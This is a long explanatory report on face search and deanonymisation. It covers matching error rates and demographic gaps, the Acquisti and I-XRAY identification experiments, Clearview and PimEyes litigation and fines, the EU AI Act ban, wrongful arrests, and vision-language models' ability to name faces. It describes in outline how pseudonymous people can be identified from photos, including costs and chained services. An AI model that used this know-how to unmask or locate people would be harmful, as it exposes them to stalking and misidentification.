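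Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup after a face search. In one case, Michigan police searched 49 million photographs and got back 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth.

### Poor photographs and unequal errors

Many photographs on pseudonymous accounts are lower in quality than a mugshot. The face may be small and in the background, or the site may have compressed the image. Bhatta, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, warn that accuracy can fall sharply when the photograph is as poor as surveillance footage and the gallery being searched contains official portraits.

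A threshold that suits clear photographs doesn't suit blurred ones. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold using clear mugshots and then degraded the search photographs, in the worst case to 14 by 14 pixels. Scores fell so far that the system accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. Lowering the threshold could recover them, but the system would then also accept more people who aren't in the gallery. The researchers cite earlier tests in which poor images pushed false-positive rates above 20%.

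Their alternative uses no threshold. They ran each search on ten separately trained versions of one recognition system and accepted a match only if all ten ranked the same person first. With clear photographs, this accepted nearly everyone who was in the gallery and rejected 92% to 94% of those who were not. With the worst photographs, it accepted only 28% to 46% of the people in the gallery, but it named at least 97% of those correctly. Bhatta and Dhakal (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, instead check whether the top-ranked candidate's other pictures also rank high, as they should if that candidate is the person in the photograph. Both methods address whether the right person is in the gallery at all, which a searcher can't tell from a single score.

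False matches are also more common for some groups than others. With the National Physical Laboratory's threshold at 0.80, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The figure for white subjects is based on so few errors that the exact ratio is uncertain, but a very large gap is consistent with NIST's findings. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) summarises those findings as showing that false-positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten or even 100, far more than miss rates do.

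Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches for every group in the laboratory's test, but the software then found subjects who were in the gallery at different rates: 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

The make-up of the gallery also affects how often false matches occur, because most look-alikes come from the same demographic group. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) found that false matches were about ten times more likely within a demographic group than between groups. When researchers filled a gallery mostly with women, false matches for women rose quickly as the gallery grew, and a gallery of mostly men put men at a disadvantage. A service that collects its pictures from the web will reproduce any demographic imbalance in them.

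A false match usually harms the look-alike, who may have no connection with the original photograph. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a grandmother in Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail because of a false match. Someone who mistakes another woman for greyheron could expose that woman to the anger meant for tidepool.

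### Naming daters and students

Acquisti and colleagues tested whether a photograph could link a pseudonym to a real name. They looked at profiles from one city on a popular American dating site whose members used pseudonyms. None of the profiles gave a real name, phone number or address. Without logging in to Facebook, where most people used their real names, the researchers then used a search engine to collect the names and main photographs of Facebook users who seemed to have a connection with the same city.

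A commercial program called PittPatt found a face in 4,959 of the 5,818 dating profiles and detected about 111,000 faces in the Facebook pictures. It compared every dating-profile face with every Facebook face, more than 500 million pairs, in about 15 hours on rented computers. A person working at the pace of the study's human judges would have needed almost 2 million hours.

At least five of these judges then compared each dating profile with the program's best match and rated how likely it was that both pictures showed the same person. At least two-thirds of the judges accepted the match for 369 profiles (6.3%), and a simple majority accepted it for 610 (10.5%). The researchers concluded that a stranger could identify about one member in ten. The judges rejected nearly nine in ten of the program's suggestions, so the program mainly served to narrow a search that people could not have completed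 on their own.

Nobody could check the names, because the daters had not revealed who they were. Some accepted pairs may have been look-alikes, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately. Other features of the experiment made the result too low. The researchers had only one Facebook picture per person and ignored the program's second and third choices, and some of the daters were not in the Facebook collection.

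The second experiment had better evidence of identity because the researchers could ask the participants. Over two days they approached people in the foyer of a college building and took three webcam pictures of each of the 93 who agreed. While each participant filled in a survey, PittPatt compared the pictures with photographs from the college's Facebook network. The full collection had 262,130 images from about 27,000 profiles. For 31% of the participants, all three graders agreed that one of the ten best matches showed the same person. Finding those ten matches took about three seconds per participant. In a separate check against a smaller collection, a third of the participants recognised themselves in the results.

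In a third experiment, the researchers used the matched profiles to guess other facts about people. They invited 29 people back, and 18 took part. The researchers had inferred five interests for each person, and on average nearly four were right. They also predicted the first five digits of participants' US Social Security numbers, using birth dates and home towns from Facebook. With four attempts per person, they were right for five of the 18. The sample is small, but random guessing would almost never have succeeded.

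The team also built a demonstration phone app that did all this in real time. It matched a face, took the name from the Facebook profile and looked it up on people-search sites, which compile addresses and other personal records. If several people shared the name, the app picked one in the same state as the phone, so it could show the wrong person's details even when the face match was correct.

The city and the college were both small candidate pools, and the researchers knew in advance where to look. They warned that a larger pool would produce more false positives. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but a search that starts without the person's location still risks false matches because it covers a billion images.

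### From phone app to camera glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a similar system that could draw on the wider web (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024, *I-XRAY*). Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses photographed a stranger's face. A face-search engine, PimEyes in the students' most successful tests, returned links to pages with matching pictures. A program downloaded those pages, and a large language model identified the person's name and occupation from the text. A people-search site then provided a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives. Another service could sometimes supply part of a Social Security number.

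The face-search engine recognised the face. The language model replaced the human reader who previously had to open several untidy pages, notice that they described the same person and pick out the right name. Acquisti and colleagues had avoided this problem by using Facebook, where each profile has a name in a fixed place. The students say that language models made it possible to automate the whole process. The glasses contributed least, and the students acknowledge that a hidden camera or a discreetly held phone would have worked as well.

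404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reports that the students tried the system on people who did not know about it. WBUR (2025) describes a young man who greeted a train passenger as if he knew him and mentioned the passenger's work. A month later, the passenger learned from a viral video how the man had done it. The students published no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the chain can work but not how often. LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* reports that the system failed on a 404 Media reporter who had opted out of PimEyes. The students kept their code private.

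Makers of camera glasses have been cautious about offering face recognition themselves. Google banned face recognition apps from its Glass headset in 2013, as Acquisti and colleagues note. Meta has come closer to offering it, and in June 2026 WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the phone app for Meta's glasses. According to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, the feature appeared designed to identify people in the camera's view. It was not switched on, but Meta had added core parts as early as January. The company said it was still only exploring the technology.

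Meta removed the code a day after WIRED discovered it, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that the code had been on 50 million phones. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) also reports the removal. Meta can still bring the feature back, and the months it spent working on it suggest more than a passing interest.

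If it does, the choice of gallery will matter more than the hardware. Glasses that recognise only the wearer's 500 contacts would give the wearer few names they did not already know. At one false match per million comparisons, they would mistake a stranger for a contact about once in 2,000 searches. Glasses connected to an index of the web could name strangers, but would also produce more false matches. I-XRAY used a web index, without any face recognition feature from Meta.

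## Disputes over face-search companies

The students who built I-XRAY used PimEyes, which had already indexed billions of pictures from the web, so they did not have to collect faces themselves. PimEyes sells searches to anyone, while Clearview AI, an American company with a similar index, sells them to police and other government agencies. Neither company asks the people in the photographs for permission. Several European regulators consider this illegal, but both companies are still in business.

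### Who can search, and at what price

Clearview finds pictures of faces using crawlers, programs that move from page to page across the public web. Clearview's database holds tens of billions of these pictures, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). noyb, an Austrian privacy group, reports that the company itself claims more than 60 billion. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Hamilton (2026) observes that the web pages found by a search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name.

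Private companies once used Clearview to identify people in surveillance footage, and noyb lists Walmart and Bank of America among its past users. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit with the ACLU. The settlement permanently bars it from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with Illinois's biometric privacy law. According to Judge Hamilton, its customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors since 2022 at the latest. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the company is also testing InquiryIQ, a tool that looks for a person's possible addresses, employers and aliases.

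PimEyes advertises a search engine "available for everyone", with results in under five seconds from billions of images. It presents the service as a way for people to find pictures of themselves, but the technology does not stop customers from searching for other people's faces. In 2022 Biometric Update reported that PimEyes took its pictures from sources such as blogs and news sites, not social media. PimEyes might therefore find a person's photo on a staff page or in a local newspaper story but miss one on a pseudonymous social media account. The company also advertises "99.5% search accuracy", but this figure means little without a false-match rate and the size of the gallery.

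Other public services openly invite customers to look up other people. FaceCheck.ID searches social media, news sites and mugshots, and suggests using it to check whether an online date is a swindler. That is a reasonable concern, and a face search can expose a fraudster who has stolen a stranger's photographs. But a customer can also use the same search to find someone who has cut off contact.

These searches are cheap. The New York Times reported in 2022 that PimEyes charged $29.99 a month. FaceSearch, a smaller service, offers two free searches, a $5 weekly plan that unlocks links to the matching pages, and a $50 monthly plan with 2,500 searches, or two cents each. Clearview sells to agencies, and 404 Media reported in September 2025 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had agreed to pay it $3.75 million.

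Tarrick's former partner could not get a Clearview account, but he could afford a week of FaceSearch. He already has pictures of Tarrick to search with, and if the service has indexed the birdwatching site, the harbour photograph will lead him to her account.

People can ask these companies to remove their pictures. PimEyes has an opt-out page and FaceCheck.ID has a removal form. The ACLU settlement required Clearview to create an opt-out programme for Illinois residents. Judge Hamilton notes that Clearview has since extended the programme to other states, or stopped doing business in them, where new privacy laws required it. California and Virginia have such laws, but New York does not, although its senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

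Nobody publishes a count of how often customers use face search to stalk or harass people, and victims may never learn how someone found them. In *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), the journalist Kashmir Hill describes one case, in which a man used PimEyes to learn the real names of women in pornographic videos, then searched for explicit pictures of women he knew. Identifying performers who work under stage names in this way is a clear case of deanonymisation and requires no skill.

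### Illinois and the class settlement

The most effective American law against face search is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). It requires private companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as scans of face geometry. Unlike most privacy laws, which leave enforcement to officials, BIPA lets the people affected sue. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proof of financial loss. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA lawsuit.

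Illinois amended the law in 2024 to limit damages to one award per person, and a federal appeals court has held that the limit also applies to older cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). If a company recklessly scanned 20 pictures of one resident, the most that person could win in a federal court in Illinois falls from $100,000 to $5,000, but a company that has scanned millions of residents could still owe billions.

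After The New York Times revealed Clearview's business in January 2020, people across the United States sued the company, and a judicial panel sent eleven cases to a federal court in Chicago. The plaintiffs represented everyone in the country whose biometric data was in the database, with separate groups for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, whose laws offered stronger claims. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large payment. The mediator, a retired judge, later said it could not pay a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars.

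The parties then agreed to an unusual settlement that would give the plaintiffs the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company went public, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed supervisor could sell the claim or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The plaintiffs' lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million.

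Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of that money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. If all of the roughly 335 million people in the United States were in the database and filed claims, there would be about 720 million shares, worth roughly seven cents each before lawyers' fees. An Illinois resident would receive 72 cents. If only 1% filed claims, most people would receive about $7 and Illinois residents about $72.

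The settlement would also have allowed Clearview to continue its business. None of the eight original class representatives accepted it, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported an appeal against it, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Public Citizen, which represented the two people who appealed, argued that the deal required class members to endorse the activity they were suing over, since they would receive more money if Clearview's business grew.

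On 13 July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval on the narrower ground that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get a single share. Those people might deserve less because their claims are weaker, but someone with no stake in the better-paid groups should have negotiated how much less. Judge Hamilton rejected the argument that a fair settlement had to restrict Clearview's business. He wrote that the ACLU order already dealt with the strongest claims, that a trial might bankrupt the company before it paid anyone, and that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. The case has returned to the lower court, where the parties can negotiate again or go to trial.

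This leaves people outside Illinois with little protection against having their photos collected. American litigation has changed who can search Clearview's database, which matters a great deal to someone hiding from a former partner, but it has not emptied the database or stopped the government from using it.

### Does British law reach an American company?

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph on a public page is still personal data, and an embedding that a company uses to identify someone has special protection. A company needs a legal basis to process either. The main dispute in Britain has been whether this law applies to Clearview.

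In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview has no British customers, so it challenged the Commissioner's authority. The UK GDPR covers a company based abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview argued that it only supplied a search tool, and that any monitoring was done by foreign police and security agencies, whose activities lie outside British regulation. A lower tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction.

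The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring, even if no human watches anyone, when the company or somebody else may later use the data to profile a person. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to its customers' monitoring. As for the foreign agencies, the relevant exemption covers activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and a private company does not gain it by selling to another country's police. The tribunal accepted three of the Commissioner's four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

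Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner, argued in writing that only governments can claim the protection that international law gives to states, and that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that it monitors people and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A photograph seldom shows where its subject lives, so the company may struggle to separate British residents from everyone else.

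No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Even if Clearview loses, the case will go back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the fine and the order were justified. A final decision could therefore come well over four years after the Commissioner issued the fine and order.

A Canadian court has reached a similar conclusion about jurisdiction. Clearview left Canada while privacy commissioners were investigating it, then argued that British Columbia's law no longer applied. On 18 February 2026, the province's Court of Appeal ruled that leaving the market did not free the company from rules about the residents whose pictures it had collected, as Thompson and Macklin (2026) explain in *BC Court of Appeal affirms extraterritorial reach of BC privacy law*.

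### Why the fines go unpaid

In the European Union, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total, about half of what the plaintiffs' lawyers in Chicago estimated the company was worth. According to noyb, Clearview did not challenge the decisions.

The Dutch case shows that a clear legal victory can achieve little. In May 2024 the Dutch data protection authority decided that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the faces of people in the Netherlands, had not properly informed them, and had ignored two people who asked what data it held on them. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* records a fine of €30.5 million and four orders to end the violations. Ignoring the orders could cost Clearview another €5.1 million. The company lodged no objection and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws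 & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Tech Monitor reported that Clearview called the decision "unenforceable". A later update to Werner (2024), *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, reports that Clearview had still not paid by mid-2025.

Clearview's prediction has held so far for practical reasons. A regulator normally collects a fine by seizing money or property in its own country, and Clearview has no office in the EU. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award compensation, but they traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines and penalties. European regulators also cannot threaten Clearview's sales, because its customers are elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that France fined the company again in May 2023 for not paying the first €20 million, but the second fine is just as hard to collect.

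Regulators and campaigners are therefore looking at the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which treats some data protection violations as crimes. If prosecutors act on the complaint, they could use Europe's cross-border police procedures, and a manager who travels to Europe could face arrest. That risk puts pressure on individuals that a company fine does not.

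The fines have had some effect. The Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they would break the law by using Clearview, which helps keep European police forces from using it. Dutch police are therefore less likely to run a Clearview search on a Dutch resident, but an American agency can still search for the same face.

### PimEyes and its changing address

PimEyes does serve the European public, which might give a regulator more leverage over it. In July 2020 a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained about the company to the data protection authority in Hamburg. The authority closed the case in November 2025. It considered PimEyes's conduct unlawful but only sent the company an "information letter".

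The authority explained that PimEyes is based in Dubai and does not answer enquiries. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* points out that the company had also claimed addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize during the proceedings, which the authority apparently never checked. The complainant sued the authority on 30 April 2026, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026). If he wins, the authority will have to reconsider the complaint.

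In the lawsuit, noyb suggests ways to act against a company that hides its location. The authority could freeze PimEyes's money in Europe, order the firms that provide its technical services to delete data, or proceed against its managing director, who is Georgian. These steps might not work, but noyb argues that a regulator cannot give up merely because it suspects they will fail. The argument is strong in PimEyes's case because the company takes payments from the public and must have somebody to process them. Regulators have no comparable target in Europe when they act against Clearview.

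In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained about PimEyes to the Information Commissioner in 2022, warning that people could use it for harassment. The Commissioner has fined Clearview, whose customers are mostly police, but has announced no similar penalty for PimEyes, which a stalker can use. Across Europe, most enforcement has been against Clearview, which has a known address and a public profile.

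### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The EU has since passed a ban aimed directly at this business. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. It is illegal to sell such a system, to put it into service for that purpose or to use it. Under the GDPR, a company can argue that it had a legitimate reason to collect a picture, but that is no defence under the AI Act if the scraping is untargeted.

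The ban covers only "untargeted" collection of faces, so investigators who gather pictures of one particular suspect do not violate it. It also does not cover databases from other sources, such as passport photographs or mugshots. The ban applies to creating and expanding a database, so it is less clear whether searching a collection that a company completed before 2025 breaks the law. The GDPR still applies in all these cases. The Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for national security.

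The AI Act's reach abroad may also be narrower than the GDPR's. The Act covers foreign companies that offer a system in the EU or whose system's output is used there. That probably includes PimEyes, which European customers can use. Clearview could argue that the Act doesn't cover it because it sells only to agencies outside the EU, even though its database contains many European faces. The GDPR is better suited to that situation because it can apply to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU.

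The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A face-search firm with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk at most €1.4 million, a small fraction of what the Dutch authority imposed under the GDPR. Collecting the fine from a company in New York or Dubai would be no easier than before.

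### What investigators have gained

Supporters of face search argue that it identifies people whom investigators could not otherwise find, and some cases support them. In *Your Face Is Not Your Own* (2021), Hill describes an American investigation into photographs of a man abusing a young girl, whom nobody had been able to identify from his face. An investigator searched for the man's face with Clearview, which returned a picture of two other people at a bodybuilding show in Las Vegas, with the suspect in the background behind the counter of a company's booth. Agents asked the company who had worked at the booth, and the man later received a 35-year prison sentence.

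This case is good evidence for a very large index, since a gallery of mugshots would not have contained a bystander at a trade show. But the picture had no caption naming the man, so the agents still had to get his name from his employer.

Defence lawyers have also used Clearview's index. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a Florida man charged with vehicular homicide said he had been a passenger in the car. A stranger who had pulled him from the wreck could confirm this, but nobody knew the stranger's name. The man's lawyers found the witness by running the stranger's face from police video through Clearview, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The Chicago judge who approved the class settlement also noted that Clearview had helped solve crimes and clear people of them.

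Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) reports that an operation with a child protection group located 34 missing children and teenagers. That figure covers the whole operation, so it does not show how many of them were found through face search, or how many the police would have found anyway. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs has also sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations.

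Interpol, the international police organisation, reported a much larger operation in September 2026. *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images* (Amir, 2026) reports that Interpol took 108,076 faces from terrorist propaganda and identified 126 suspected fighters. According to *Police Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition software, software discarded 94% of the images and investigators reviewed the remaining 6,362. That is about one identified suspect for every 50 images reviewed, although several images may show the same person.

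The software clearly reduced the work, because investigators could skip more than 100,000 pictures. Its accuracy is unclear, since the totals do not include how many of the 126 identifications later proved correct or how many suspects the software discarded. The operation also does not settle the dispute over scraping, because Interpol could search its own collection of photographs from member countries without an index of the public's personal photographs.

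### Wrong names from police and immigration agents

The same searches can put innocent people in jail. The New York Times reported in 2023 that detectives in Louisiana had used Clearview to try to identify a man who bought designer handbags with a stolen card. The match led them to a Georgia resident who said he had never been to Louisiana. Police arrested him and held him for six days. The papers supporting the arrest did not mention face recognition, so his lawyer had to work out why the police suspected him.

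This secrecy makes it impossible to say how common such arrests are. The nine cases that Argueta and colleagues list are only ones that became public. The grandmother in Tennessee spent far longer in jail than the man in Georgia. A defendant who never learns about the search can't challenge it. Because of the secrecy, successful searches may also go unrecorded, so neither side can calculate what share of searches helps or harms.

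Procedural rules can reduce the danger without banning the technology. Under a 2024 settlement with a man they had wrongly arrested, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or put the matched person in a photo lineup without other evidence. The lineup rule matters because Argueta and colleagues found that searching a large gallery turns up look-alikes who can fool a witness too.

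American immigration agents use face recognition in the street, where there is less time to check a result. According to YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026), agents had used ICE's phone app, Mobile Fortify, for more than 100,000 scans by January 2026, and people cannot refuse to be scanned. In one case in Oregon, the app returned two names for the same woman, and both were wrong. The conflicting results should have warned the agents not to rely on either name, though a single case cannot establish the app's error rate.

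The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, has denied keeping a database of protesters. It has also said that Mobile Fortify does not scrape social media or use publicly available data. If that is right, a ban on scraping would not affect the app, because the government already has photographs of travellers and visa applicants. ICE also has Clearview, and a document that 404 Media obtained in July 2026 lists face recognition apps among the tools available to its officials, as Cushing and Masnick describe on Techdirt. ICE could then use a photograph from a protest to identify someone who criticises it under a pseudonym, without going to court or issuing the kind of subpoena that the ACLU is fighting.

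### The ClarityCheck exposure

People-search companies also create a risk by storing the pictures their customers submit. In 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than 9 million image files in an online database that anyone could open without a password. *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the files belonged to ClarityCheck, a US-registered company that offers to find names and social media profiles from a photograph.

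ClarityCheck denied that the images were publicly exposed, arguing that search engines did not list the web addresses needed to view them. Fowler had found the addresses in the code of the company's website. He alerted the company more than once, but it restricted access only after WIRED contacted it in July. Nobody has established how long the files were open or whether anyone else copied them.

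ClarityCheck says that it does not use face recognition, which compares the faces themselves. An ordinary image search looks for copies of a picture or for similar pictures. BIPA and the AI Act's scraping ban both concern face data, so a service that does not measure faces may fall outside them, but this distinction matters much less to a person whose photograph was in the database. ClarityCheck requires customers to confirm that they own a picture, appear in it or have permission to upload it, but as Arntz notes, a checkbox does not stop anyone from lying. A person who has never visited the site can therefore end up in such a collection because someone else uploaded their photograph to find out their name.

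## Whether general-purpose models name the people they see

PimEyes and Clearview are built to match faces. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have broader uses, but anyone can show one a photograph and ask who is in it. A vision-language model can arrive at a name in three ways. It may have learned the face from captioned pictures during training. It may find the name elsewhere in the photograph, for example on a badge or the back of a team shirt. Or it may use an outside tool, such as a web search or a face matcher.

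These routes expose different people. A model might recognise a film star at the harbour from her face alone, but it would probably have no information about Tarrick. If Tarrick were wearing her hospital badge, the model could read her name from it without recognising her face. To identify Tarrick without the badge, a face matcher would need only a named picture of her in its index.

### Faces learned from captions

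Vision-language models can learn to recognise faces without anyone intending it. CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model that compares images with text, learned from pictures on the web and their captions. Training moved each picture's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. When thousands of pictures of a politician have the politician's name in their captions, the embeddings of the face and the name end up close together.

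*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) uses this effect to test whether a model's training data included a particular person. If the model matches the face to the right name, the two probably appeared together in its training data. The experiments showed that such models can learn the connection even if the person appears only a few times in the data, which puts people with a small public role, such as local councillors, at risk. However, CLIP only has to choose among names it is given, which is easier than producing the name itself, as a chatbot must.

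How well a model names people depends heavily on its training data. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) describes a model trained on videos, where people's names appeared only when the subtitles mentioned them. Choosing among 120 celebrities, it was right less than 11% of the time (guessing would give 0.8%), and it reliably recognised only a few very famous people, such as Oprah Winfrey. CLIP did well with most of the celebrities. The researchers reasoned that a model that struggles with 120 names would struggle much more with a random person, who could have any name.

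Some recent models are not much better. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a small trial in which the open model InternVL3.5 received four pictures of each of five celebrities. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, Cristiano Ronaldo once and Lionel Messi never, and it twice labelled Messi as Ronaldo. Across the 20 pictures, it gave nine right names and nine wrong ones, and answered only twice that it did not know.

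Private people have some protection from this route because few captioned pictures of them exist. Tarrick has one, on the hospital's staff page, and a given model may never have trained on it. The greater danger for her is a wrong answer, since a model may still give a name for a face it can't recognise.

### Names from the rest of the picture

A model that names a public figure in a photograph may have relied on the scene, such as a footballer's shirt or a president's podium, rather than the face. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the public figure's face in famous photographs with a synthetic one and leaving everything else unchanged. When 36 models were asked who was in the pictures, some still named the original person, in up to 72.7% of responses. Kimi-K3, one of the strongest open models, did so 62.1% of the time.

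Poor face recognition doesn't fully explain this. The researchers also showed the models the replacement face on its own. Even for pictures where Kimi-K3 correctly rejected that face, it judged the full edited photograph authentic 63.6% of the time, apparently because the familiar scene outweighed the face.

The reverse test gave a similar result. Bao and colleagues inserted well-known people, all of whom Kimi-K3 could identify from a portrait, into scenes where they could not have been. When asked whether each picture was authentic and why, Kimi-K3 identified the out-of-place person or the contradiction in 5.8% of cases. The rate was 53.7% when the out-of-place item was an object, such as a jet airliner in a picture from 1900. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash did best with people, at 27.5%.

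A correct name is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised a face. Naming people from context could also mislead a searcher who shows a model a private photograph. If Tarrick were standing beside a boat with its owner's surname on the stern, a model might attach that surname to her.

Context in an image puts private people at more risk than a model's memory does, because a legible badge can identify someone who has no public profile. Identification from context is also harder for developers to block, because reading signs and labels is one of the main reasons people show pictures to an assistant, and a rule against naming faces does not obviously cover a name that anyone could read.

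Tools extend this route. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the models can crop or transform an image and search the web while working on a question. A model with these abilities could enlarge a blurred badge and look up the name, or search for the logo on a jacket and find the club's membership page, without comparing faces.

The third route can also include real face recognition if someone connects a separate matcher to the model. The two Harvard students did this with PimEyes. The unreleased NameTag code in the app for Meta's glasses worked similarly. Digital Trends, summarising WIRED's findings, reports that the software could convert a face into a biometric signature, compare it with signatures stored on the wearer's phone and alert the wearer to a match. In such a system the matcher determines who can be named, and the language model's own memory for faces hardly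 matters.

### How well general-purpose models compare faces

Without a matcher, a searcher could still give a model the harbour photograph and the staff portrait and ask whether they show the same woman. Researchers call this verification, and standard datasets exist for it. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave open models the same kind of test that dedicated face recognisers take. Each dataset has 6,000 pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person twice, so guessing scores 50%. The percentages of correct answers include these:

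| Model | Ordinary web photographs (LFW) | Different poses (CPLFW) | About 30 years apart (AgeDB-30) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet-50, a dedicated recogniser | 99.83 | 92.08 | 98.28 | 97.31 |
| IResNet-50 trained on synthetic faces | 98.27 | 85.60 | 90.40 | 92.81 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.28 | 75.28 | 66.03 | 81.10 |
| Valley2 | 92.93 | 74.55 | 60.75 | 78.90 |
| FaceLLM-8B, tuned for faces | 90.65 | 73.50 | 53.38 | 73.99 |
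| InternVL3-38B | 90.10 | 71.20 | 55.72 | 72.55 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

On ordinary photographs, the gap between 93.28% and 99.83% is the difference between about 403 mistakes in 6,000 pairs and about ten. The gap widens when the two pictures are decades apart, which matters because a staff portrait may be old. LLaVA got exactly half the pairs right in every test, the score it would get by giving the same answer each time. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, but only up to a point. InternVL3 averaged 61.65% with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), 72.10% with 8 billion and 72.55% with 38 billion.

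Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel suggest that general-purpose models can describe a person but are often not precise enough to tell whether two pictures show the same person. Dedicated recognisers are trained for that task, whereas a caption such as "a smiling woman on a quay" does not teach a model what distinguishes her from another smiling woman.

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters by having them score how alike two sets of pictures were. It reports each model's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the model accepts pairs of different people as often as it rejects pairs of the same person. On the IJB-C dataset, FaceLLM had the lowest rate, 5.13%, followed by Qwen2-VL-7B at 8.54%. On a second dataset, RFW, FaceLLM's rate was 29.46%. The paper attributes the difference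 to IJB-C having far more pictures of each person, about 20 on average, which let the models average their scores over more pictures.

Even the better figure is too poor for searching a large collection. At a false match rate of 5.13%, comparing Tarrick's face with 10,000 strangers would produce about 513 false matches, whereas the police software in the National Physical Laboratory's test made about one false match in 6.6 million comparisons at a threshold of 0.80. The models were also very slow because they had to examine every pair of pictures afresh instead of comparing stored embeddings. Testing each one on at most 10,000 pairs of picture sets took about 20 days of computing on a powerful processor. Models like these could help a searcher check a short list, though not reliably.

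The models also do worst on different groups in different tests. Öztürk and colleagues found that white subjects had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models that gave usable scores on IJB-C. On RFW, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that seven of the eight multimodal models, including FaceLLM, were least accurate on faces in the dataset's African group.

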